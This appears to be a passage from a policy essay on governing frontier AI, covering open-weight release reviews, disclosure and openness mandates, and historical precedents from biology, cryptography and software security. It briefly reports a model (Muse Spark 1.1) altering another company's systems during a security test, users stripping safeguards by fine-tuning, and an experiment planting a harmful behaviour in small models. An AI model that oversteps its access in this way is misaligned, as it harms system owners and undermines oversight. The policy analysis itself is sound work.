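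In an essay with the same title, Amodei compared this system to aviation safety, where an aircraft must pass technical tests. He had previously favoured disclosure laws because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. He now thought disclosure was not enough, citing the cyber risks revealed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software flaws. He accepted that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and noted that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until they are hard to manage.

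Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Amodei's reply to the charge that such rules would shield large companies from competition. He said Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. Anthropic's June proposal would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. But a company below both financial limits could publish a dangerous model without review, and the unilateralist's curse is a problem because one such release may be enough to cause harm.

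Another approach, suggested by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, is to set stricter release conditions for more capable models. In the most sensitive areas, only verified users might receive the weights, and only for approved purposes. The conditions could begin as voluntary standards and later become binding law.

The article illustrates the present system with gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose release OpenAI delayed in July 2025 to run more safety tests. OpenAI trained a version to perform malicious tasks and concluded that this version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Shared tiers would hold all three companies to the same standard. Regulators would still have to decide where each tier begins, and verified users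 could still leak the weights.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objected that the government's voluntary reviews apparently left out open models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants Congress to make reviews mandatory for both open and closed models. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy saw no reason to test version 1.2 less rigorously than version 1.1.

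Some people think such tests are pointless because users can strip the safeguards from an open model within minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. That does not make testing the original version informative, but testing what the model can do after fine-tuning, as Seger and her co-authors recommend, would address the problem.

### Can a government ban published weights?

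MacCarthy argues that mandatory reviews will have little force unless the government also bans models that fail them. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, considers a ban useless: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." In Peng's view, law-abiding American companies and researchers would lose access, while criminals abroad would still download the files.

This objection is much weaker against a review before publication, because the government is then dealing with a known company whose staff and revenue are within its reach. Thieves could still steal the weights, so Anthropic's proposal also includes security requirements.

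For weights that are already public, MacCarthy would put pressure on intermediaries. Most people download models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and those services are subject to American law. Governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though some criminals still obtain them. A banned model would similarly still circulate illegally, but ordinary companies and users would be unlikely to seek it out.

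The comparison with guns is imperfect, because someone has to make and smuggle each gun, while one copy of a model can supply the whole world. How much a ban achieves depends on the harm. If many casual users are making fake sexual images, making the software harder to find should reduce the number of victims. But a single determined group might be enough to start a pandemic, and a group capable of the laboratory work could probably find a banned file. Controlling access to rented computers would hinder some groups that wanted to run the largest models, but it would not stop a foreign state with its own chips or anyone using a model small enough for a personal computer.

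MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach companies and computers abroad. He hopes for cooperation with China, which already works with the United States against child abuse networks and online scams. He would also require every developer, foreign or domestic, to follow US safety rules to gain access to the American market. A company with many American customers might choose to wait rather than lose that market. A foreign developer that gives its weights away and earns little in the United States would have much less to lose.

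## Should the law ever require developers to be open?

A law can make developers release more than they want to, as well as stop them from releasing too much. It could require them to disclose facts about a model, let researchers or regulators examine it, share it with competitors, or publish its weights. These duties differ greatly in what they cost a developer, because publishing a model's weights gives away much of the product and publishing its test results does not.

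### Disclosing facts about a model

Legislators have done more to require disclosure than to impose the other duties. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already require some disclosure, and members of Congress proposed more in 2026. One bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the rules would cover models that have more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, took more than 10^26 calculations to train, or pose significant risks to security, civil rights or public health. A Senate bill would make companies tell the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they train on (Weld, 2026, *AI Cos. Would Have To Disclose Training Under Bipartisan Bill*).

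The main argument for these bills is accountability. Authors can't object to a use of their work that they don't know about, and customers can't compare the safety of models if the test results are secret. Some companies also see an advantage in a federal rule. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill* reports that the industry has asked for one national standard to replace differing state laws.

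Developers object that detailed disclosures can reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Lawmakers have mostly responded by allowing redactions. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that frontier AI laws commonly require companies to publish their safety frameworks, often in redacted form. But a company that redacts its own document may be tempted to remove information that is merely embarrassing.

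The House bill exempts fully open-source models, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar exemption from some of the EU's documentation duties. Such exemptions make sense for a model published with its training data, but less so for one published as weights alone, which don't reveal that data.

### Giving regulators access

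Access lets outsiders check a company's disclosures, which they may doubt. Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing and Seger's proposal for government auditors would both give officials access before release. A House bill announced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu deals with access after something goes wrong, and would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the model's weights and operating records for investigators.

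The security objection is fairly weak here, because inspectors can work on the developer's own computers without taking a copy of the weights. A bigger problem is finding inspectors who know what to test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework proposed by OpenAI and found that it covered how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how to measure risks, set thresholds or create the institutions to assess models.

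### Sharing with competitors

Some AI companies compete with the customers who buy access to their models, and could give those customers slower service or worse terms. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes requiring dominant companies to offer everyone equal service quality on fair terms and to disclose how they route requests. These duties would apply only if evidence showed that a company had become a gatekeeper. Competitors could use the model but would not receive its weights.

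Existing American antitrust law offers competitors little help. They could argue that a model is an "essential facility", meaning something they can't do business without, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) says this is very hard to prove. A court rejected that argument in a dispute over collecting data from LinkedIn, although it had other grounds for ordering LinkedIn to stop blocking access. The argument is especially hard to make when several companies offer similar models, because customers can switch.

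A duty to help competitors could also change what a developer charges. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a developer that supplies an app company and expects a rival developer to arrive later. The more the app company uses the first developer's model, the better it gets at adapting that model. The developer therefore has a reason to charge little at first, so that the app company builds up experience it would lose by switching.

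Suppose the law makes the developer publish everything that helps people adapt its model. Some of that information also makes the rival's model easier to adapt, so the app company will switch anyway. The developer no longer gains from a low initial fee, so it raises the fee. The app company may then invest less in its product, despite having more information. The law makes society worse off if this early harm exceeds the later benefit of easier switching.

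This result holds only under certain conditions. Under others in the same economic model, compulsory openness does no harm or improves welfare, and the problem can disappear if the app company's experience is useful with any AI model.

### Publishing the weights

The simplest argument for compulsory publication is that taxpayers who paid for a model have some claim to a copy, but private companies pay for most leading models. Another argument is about power. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that keeping the most capable models behind paywalls could lead to "digital feudalism". But most defenders of open weights, including the signatories of the July 2026 letter, ask for the freedom to publish rather than a law that requires every company to do so.

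A general duty to publish models would reduce the reward for spending hundreds of millions of dollars on one. It could also force a developer to publish a dangerous model, and nobody could undo that. Lawmakers could exempt dangerous models, but a regulator would then have to test models before publication, much as it would under a law restricting release.

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) suggests a compromise. A company that launches a frontier model would have one to three months to publish a small one with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, made with the same data and trained to imitate the original. Researchers could study the small model for flaws and apply what they learned to the large one. Companies that didn't comply could face fines or a temporary ban on new releases. The paper estimates that a small model with 8 billion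 parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier training budget.

The plan depends on safety methods carrying over from small models to large ones. In one experiment it cites, researchers planted a harmful behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters, then suppressed it by adjusting the model's internal activity. They transferred the adjustment to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where the behaviour fell from nearly all trials to under 5%. The experiment is only weak support for the plan, because those models were three and six times larger than the first, whereas under the proposed law the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times larger than its public version.

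The proposal cites evidence that developers can shrink a model while losing less than 2% of its capability, but it also predicts that the small models will be too limited for serious misuse or for competition with the original. If shrinking works that well, the small model may be dangerous or commercially valuable too. The security test that the proposal requires before publication would therefore be very important.

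### Openness by licence

Programmers have required openness of one another for decades without a special law. Under a copyleft licence, anyone may use, change and share a program, but anyone who distributes it must also offer its source code on the same terms. The original author chooses the licence freely, but copyright law makes its terms binding on people who later distribute the program. If they break the terms, they lose their permission to copy it.

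Enforcing these licences usually depends on the copyright holder. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, is trying to change that by suing the television maker Vizio for source code as a buyer of its products. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), copyright holders had brought all earlier American cases over the same licence. A California judge tentatively ruled for the Conservancy in December 2025, according to the Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). If buyers can sue, many more people will be able to enforce these licences.

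Copyleft works less well for AI models. The duty to share usually arises when someone distributes software, and a company that offers its model only as a hosted service does not distribute it. A licence was written to close this gap, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes it as partially successful at best. It is also unclear whether copyright protects weights, since no person writes them.

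The duty to be open could also depend on the material used in training. *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, 2025) proposed a licence that would require models trained on copyleft code to be open too. Existing licences may not do this. IViR's *Share Alike and ML*, a study of EU copyright law, found serious problems in applying terms such as "adapted material" to trained models. Even if the new licence held up in court, a developer could avoid it by training on other code.

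### How openness affects the race

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an early analysis of these trade-offs. It is mainly about sharing source code and scientific ideas, which large AI companies did far more freely then than they do now. A lab that chooses to share its work probably speeds up progress, but the effect of requiring everyone to share is less certain. Ideas would spread faster and companies would duplicate less work, though they might invest less in ideas that rivals could immediately copy.

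Bostrom worried most about the last stage of a race to build AI more capable than people. Developers with the same code would be close together in such a race. A developer that needs six months to make a finished system safe can take that time and stay ahead if its lead is a year, but not if its lead is a month. With a small lead, it would also risk falling behind if it added a safeguard that made the system much slower.

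This seems to conflict with Gan's finding that complete openness could slow a race, but that finding concerns labs that race to get ahead. Bostrom had in mind a careful leader that would use its advantage to test and fix its system. Openness does more harm if the leader is careful than if it would keep racing.

Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. It would make a small group less likely to keep the gains from AI for itself, and outsiders could help with safety. Their help may be especially useful because developers get clear feedback about what a system can do but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe.

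Bostrom's conclusions therefore depend on what developers share. He favored openness about safety methods as long as it did not reveal too much else, and generally welcomed openness about goals and plans. He thought information about capabilities would help governments prepare but might intensify the race. Sharing code was riskiest near the end of that race. A company could share early and stop later, but then nobody could rely on its openness as a promise to share the benefits. Publishing weights raises Bostrom's concern more sharply than publishing code does, because the recipient doesn't have to pay for training.

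### Research papers

Science offers a rare comparison between asking researchers for openness and requiring it. In May 2005 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began asking grantees to deposit their papers in PubMed Central, a free online archive. In the first eight months authors deposited 1,636 of about 43,000 eligible papers, or under 4%, according to *Open access*, an article giving a commercial publisher's view. This count excludes papers that journals deposited automatically.

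According to NNLM's *Update on the NIH Public Access Policy* (2006), an advisory group recommended making the NIH's policy mandatory in November 2005. Congress did so two years later, for papers accepted from April 2008.

| Period | NIH policy | Papers deposited |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 to December 2007 | Request | 19% |
| April to August 2008 | Requirement | 56% |
| End of 2009 | Requirement | 70% |
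| 2012 | Requirement | 75% |

The first two figures come from NIH (2009) and count papers from all sources. The later ones come from Poynder (2012), who gives a lower figure of 49% for the end of 2008. On either count, the rate more than doubled within a year. NIH also made it easier for authors and publishers to submit papers in 2008, which probably helped. But it had already spent almost three years encouraging deposits and building a submission system, with little success.

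Making deposit compulsory did not by itself ensure compliance. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, had required open access since 2006, but compliance was only 55% in 2012. NIH had tied its rule to paperwork that researchers could not avoid, by requiring them to give a paper's archive number when they cited it in a grant application or progress report.

Both funders then began to withhold money. Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014) reports that Wellcome held back 63 grant payments in a year and that compliance with its policy rose. *Top health research funders’ guidance on selecting journals for funded research* reports that by 2016, 90% of papers funded by NIH and Wellcome were free to read, compared with 55% for Canada's main health research funder. These figures include papers that were free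 on a journal's own site, so they aren't directly comparable with the deposit rates.

Some publishers had feared for their journals, and the law let them keep papers out of the archive for up to a year. Elliot Maxwell, who wrote a report on the policy's first four years, told Congress there was no persuasive evidence of harm to research, according to AIP, a physics organisation. NIH ended the permitted delay in July 2025.

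### Clinical trials

Drug companies have a stronger reason to withhold results, because a failed trial can hurt sales. In 2005 the editors of leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not entered in a public registry at the start. The editors had no legal authority, but researchers wanted to publish in their journals. In 2007 a US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required their organisers to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website.

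*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials that companies had used to win approval for psychiatric and neurological drugs, comparing those from before the law applied with those the law covered.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 65 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Results posted | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Trials without a positive result that went unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
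| Trials without a positive result published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The improvement in posted results looks larger than it was, because the journal editors had demanded only registration, and ClinicalTrials.gov had no results database until the law made one necessary. Still, 36 of the 101 earlier trials went unregistered, even though registration was already possible and the journals expected it from 2005.

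Compliance was worse where companies had less to gain from the regulator. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* looked at 300 finished trials of drugs and other treatments already on the market. Only 68% had posted results, and most of those took a year or longer. The government could not fine offenders until it issued a further rule in 2016, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. Before then, a company that already had approval for its drug had much less to lose by not complying than one still seeking approval.

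### The human genome

Scientists have also kept a demanding promise of openness without a law requiring it. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and administrators met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of human DNA. They came from the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, according to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*. They agreed to put raw data online immediately and not to seek patents. *The Bermuda Triangle* explains that the larger laboratories were to release new stretches of DNA sequence automatically every day. One aim was to stop those laboratories from gaining a privileged position.

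The publicly funded laboratories largely followed these Bermuda Principles, although sharing data meant giving up a head start over their rivals. The conditions were unusually favourable because there were few large laboratories, others could see whether new data appeared, and the organisations paying for the work had helped write the rules. A laboratory that withheld its data risked losing its next grant. Celera, a private company founded in 1998 to sequence the genome, didn't depend on those grants and didn't follow the principles.

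### How far the comparison goes

Like Celera, most leading AI developers don't need research grants, so governments can't make them open by threatening to withhold the money. A duty of openness would have to rely on fines, public contracts or permission to sell. A developer that publishes its best model's weights may also lose its main source of income, while researchers lose little by depositing a paper they have already published.

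Clinical trials are a better guide to disclosure of AI tests, because they too involve private companies with results they might prefer to hide. Registering a trial lets outsiders know it exists before anyone knows how it will turn out. An AI developer can run many safety tests and publish only the flattering results. A similar rule for AI would make developers list important tests in advance and report every result.

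None of these cases offers much support for requiring developers to publish weights. Readers can use a paper to check how its authors reached their results. Weights, as *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) points out, are only the finished product, and outsiders can't verify a developer's safety claims without the training data and methods. A mistake would also be harder to correct. A funder can demand a missing paper later, but a government that had forced a company to publish a dangerous model could not undo the release.

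## How has voluntary restraint worked in science and security research?

The genome laboratories that met in Bermuda promised to publish quickly. Scientists have also promised each other, or a government, to hold work back. The best-known cases come from gene splicing, cryptography, influenza research and software security.

### Gene splicing and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put the experiment off.

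In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria that could copy it. Nobody enforced the moratorium, but few laboratories had mastered the technique, and a scientist who violated the moratorium would have wanted to publish the result, so colleagues would probably have found out. No breach was ever discovered. The request was also fairly easy to honour, since it covered a narrow set of experiments and lasted only about seven months. Several of the signatories led the field and had the most to gain from going ahead.

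About 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to replace the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists would still put off the most dangerous ones. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now opposed restrictions. On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that they might be liable if their work injured someone, which seems to have made them take the decision more seriously. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and only a few people voted against it.

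In June 1976 NIH, which paid for much of the research, turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines. Scientists at institutions with NIH grants for this work had to comply or risk losing the money. Outsiders could check the work against the guidelines, and they soon found breaches. In 1977 a reporter for *Science* revealed that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned a rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the required approval, and NIH took away some of his grants.

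The NIH guidelines did not cover private companies without NIH money. Genentech, the first well-known gene-splicing company, was founded a few months before NIH issued them. NIH invited companies to register their projects voluntarily, and several did, but it could not punish those that refused. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to cover everyone, but scientists lobbied against them and none passed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 that bound both Harvard and private laboratories, and from 1978 British law required researchers to notify the authorities.

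NIH relaxed its guidelines from the end of the 1970s as evidence grew that most of the experiments were safer than feared, so it's hard to credit the moratorium with preventing a disaster. It is better evidence that a small profession will stop work for a few months when its leaders ask, and that a funder can maintain milder restrictions for decades.

### Sending papers to the code-breakers

Cryptographers received a similar request from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones. Until the 1970s, the NSA had little competition from universities. When academics began publishing strong encryption methods, the agency worried that foreign governments would adopt them or would learn that their existing codes were weak.

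In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from a home address, warned the organisers of a symposium that presenting some of the papers might break arms-export law. The symposium went ahead and the government took no action, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked academics to discuss the problem. He warned that the agency might seek legislation if they could not agree, according to Landau's *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*.

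The result was the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered and rejected compulsory review of papers. Without security clearances, they could not judge how much secrecy the NSA really needed, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

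Under a plan proposed in 1981, authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The NSA could suggest changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to follow the advice.

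George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented, fearing that a voluntary system would be a first step toward a compulsory one. The government had once used a secrecy order to threaten him with prison for disclosing an encryption device, then withdrawn the order after protests. An advisory committee at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded much of the research, also objected, calling the plan a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's mission, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*.

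Accounts conflict on how many researchers took part. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers that had gone through the procedure by 1982, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The NSA had concerns about two of them and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. But Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, judged that the system had failed, quoting a 1982 book's claim that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. That claim seems too strong given Wallerstein's count, although the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA, so the plan may not have prompted all 46 submissions.

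The procedure for submitting papers to the NSA was still formally in effect in 1996, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The NSA had asked for only a few changes, and the council saw no lasting chill on academic research. However, it gave no figure for submissions, so most researchers may have stopped using the procedure by then.

The NSA was dissatisfied with voluntary review because it would learn of an unsubmitted paper only once the paper was public, and it worried that a single "blockbuster" result might slip through. Pierce reports that the agency threatened to enforce restrictive laws when cooperation was poor. Its legal position was weak because Justice Department lawyers had concluded in 1978 that it was unconstitutional to use arms-export rules to stop private researchers from publishing. Congress never made the review compulsory,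 but in at least one grant NSF required the cryptographer Leonard Adleman to report any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while officials decided.

Compulsory secrecy could be clumsier than voluntary secrecy. In January 1987 the US Patent Office, at the Army's request, ordered three Israeli scientists not to disclose a new method of proving one's identity without revealing a password. They had already given talks about it in Israel, Europe and the United States the previous summer. Landau found signs that the NSA, the agency that knew the field best, quietly helped to get the order lifted, apparently because it saw that the order was pointless.

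### The cryptographic findings of 2026

AI has since made finding such weaknesses much faster. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, and another on a cut-down version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some codes designed to withstand quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the company had first shown the result to outside cryptographers and the US government. Independent experts said the attack was not practical.

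The companies treated other findings differently. In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards.

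Anthropic published attacks that nobody could yet use against real systems, and both companies withheld findings more relevant to systems in use. That is a sensible line, but outsiders can't check how well the companies keep to it. Outsiders can at least see a paper that should not have been published, but if a spy copied the withheld findings, the public might learn of it only after an attack. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that intelligence officials feared this kind of theft by China and notes that the companies oversee their own security.

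It is also unclear how far the government pushed for more. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of work, but that it was uncertain whether all of them did. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA later disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. In their joint statement, the companies announced no pause and defended testing models for these abilities before release. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called it critical that they act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). He was holding the companies to a voluntary promise, though it carried no penalty.

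Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research itself. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Goldwasser welcomes coordination with security agencies and agrees that researchers should disclose dangerous findings with care, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she argues that codes earn trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

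The events support her on that last point, since two rival companies independently found weaknesses within months. They also suggest that secrecy will give defenders only limited time, so it matters how quickly they act. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027. Under an executive order from June 2026, federal agencies have until 2030 to move their most important systems to the new methods for exchanging keys, and until 2035 to finish the transition. If other laboratories find the same weaknesses before then, secrecy will not have given the government enough time.

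### Pausing influenza research

Biologists faced a harder version of the Asilomar problem in 2011. H5N1 bird flu has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. An American advisory board asked the teams to leave key details out of their papers.

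In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They wanted time to explain the work's benefits and to let governments consider safeguards. The pause lasted a year, and no breach came to light. As with recombinant DNA, there were no inspectors, but only a few laboratories had the facilities for this work, and the funders knew them all.

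The pause began after the most disputed experiments were finished, and it did not keep the results private. The advisory board changed its mind after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. Before publishing, Fouchier had to get an export licence from the Dutch government, which treated the manuscript as controlled technology. His institution challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in 2013, but that ruling was set aside on procedural grounds two years later.

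Governments followed the pause with rules, mostly as conditions on government funding. In 2012 the United States ordered agencies to review the research they funded on certain dangerous microbes. In 2014 it stopped funding some experiments of this type, including ones on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and it resumed in 2017 with a new review process. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous experiments. He also asked officials for a strategy on research without federal funding, because privately funded work was still a gap in the rules nearly fifty years after the NIH guidelines.

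### Screening DNA orders

Much of modern biology depends on companies that make DNA to order. A group of them formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. Members compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. The consortium estimates that its members account for most of the world's commercial DNA synthesis capacity.

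The remaining minority of suppliers may not screen at all, and belonging to the consortium does not guarantee that a company's screening works. A failure to screen leaves no public record, because the customer receives the order as usual. Most of what outsiders know comes from tests in which researchers placed orders that a careful company should have questioned, and many companies filled them.

Screening also takes time and money, and customers who find it annoying can buy elsewhere. As in the two-developer game, the careful company loses business to the careless one, which helps explain why some large suppliers have supported compulsory rules. The US government published voluntary guidance in 2010. In 2024 it told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, which would have rewarded careful companies without regulating them directly. The May 2025 order required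 officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days and to find ways of enforcing its terms. A condition on federal grants still doesn't apply to private buyers, who can keep using suppliers that don't screen. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a law on biotechnology.

### Deadlines for fixing software

Security researchers settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. When they find a flaw in a program, they report it privately to the program's maker, give the maker a fixed time to repair it, and then publish. Attackers may use a flaw that is published before a fix exists, but a maker who is only told privately may never fix it.

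Since 2000, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has given software makers 45 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day deadline when it started in 2014, but allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. These deadlines can work without the software maker's agreement, as long as it believes that the researchers will publish.

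Both sides can easily see when a deadline has been missed. In January 2015, Google published details of a Windows flaw when its disclosure deadline passed, two days before Microsoft planned to release a fix. Microsoft publicly complained that Google had put customers at risk. Google kept the deadline but soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for software makers whose fixes were nearly ready.

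Software makers seem to fix flaws faster under the pressure of disclosure. Google reported that the average time to fix a flaw found by its Project Zero team fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. Makers had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported under its deadline from 2019 to 2021. However, these are Google's own figures, and makers may have become quicker for other reasons or given Google's reports special attention. Ashish Arora and colleagues provide better evidence in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), which compared disclosed and undisclosed flaws. They estimated that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment.

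Part of this system has recently become compulsory. Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to tell the authorities about any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

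The Act requires makers to report flaws to officials only once attacks have begun, so it does not replace the 90-day deadline, under which researchers promise to publish flaws that attackers may not have noticed. China also restricts researchers. Since 2021 its rules have required makers to report flaws to a ministry within 48 hours and have generally barred researchers from publishing before a fix is available. The ban removes most of the pressure that makes the voluntary deadline work.

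### What AI developers lack

Voluntary restraint held best when it was narrow. Berg's group named two kinds of experiment, and the influenza researchers named one. Pierce describes the same pattern in wartime. In the Second World War, American reporters largely complied with a short voluntary code that listed specific military facts, but a First World War scheme failed because newspapers outside it printed the information. The rule "do not release a dangerous model" is much vaguer than either of the biologists' requests, and the developer usually decides what counts as dangerous.

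These professions were also small. Wallerstein noted in 1982 that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and one government agency competent to judge their papers. He doubted the arrangement would suit other fields. AI looks more promising in this respect because only a few companies can build a frontier model, but thousands of people can adapt an open one. The leading companies also compete fiercely and don't depend on public grants, so they resemble Genentech in 1976 more than the university laboratories at Asilomar.

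A delay also does less good if nobody can use it to remove the danger. A software maker can repair a flaw in 90 days, and publishing the details after that harms only people who have not installed the fix. When a developer delays a model to test it, or releases it in stages as OpenAI did with GPT-2, defenders may be able to use the time to repair software flaws, but not to prepare for a new virus. For a danger like that, the developer needs to know what would make a later release acceptable, and setting a fixed waiting period does not settle that.

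Coordinated disclosure also depends on the people who find a flaw being independent of the company that made the product. Google's researchers could set a deadline for Microsoft because Microsoft did not control them. An AI developer usually finds the dangers in its own model, decides how serious they are, and chooses when to tell anyone. Outside testers could fill the researchers' role if they had enough access before release and were free to publish what they found, but most currently get that access from the developer, on terms the developer sets.

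## How have voluntary commitments worked in other industries?

Industrial companies resemble AI developers more than university scientists do, because keeping a promise costs them money that their competitors may not spend. Several industries have promised to pollute less or run their plants more safely, and researchers have had decades to measure the results.

### The selection problem

Comparing companies that joined a voluntary scheme with those that didn't can be misleading, because companies choose whether to join, and those that do may have been different from the start. Suppose ten careful factories would cut their pollution by 40% with or without a scheme, and ten careless ones by 10%. If only the careful ones join, members will cut their pollution by 30 percentage points more than non-members, even if the scheme changes nothing. This selection problem often makes a scheme look better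 than it is, because companies that already perform well find it easiest to join. Likewise, an AI developer that signs a safety pledge may be one that would have tested its models anyway.

Selection can also make a scheme look less effective than it is. Heavy polluters may join to gain a respectable label or learn from better companies, then improve slowly because their problems are harder to fix.

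One remedy is to follow the same factories before and after they join. Another is to look for something that pushed a company to join but had no direct effect on the factory under study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* If local pressure over a plant in New Jersey led Dow to join a scheme, its Louisiana plant would become a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution, so that plant's later record would be a fairer test of the scheme.

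### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

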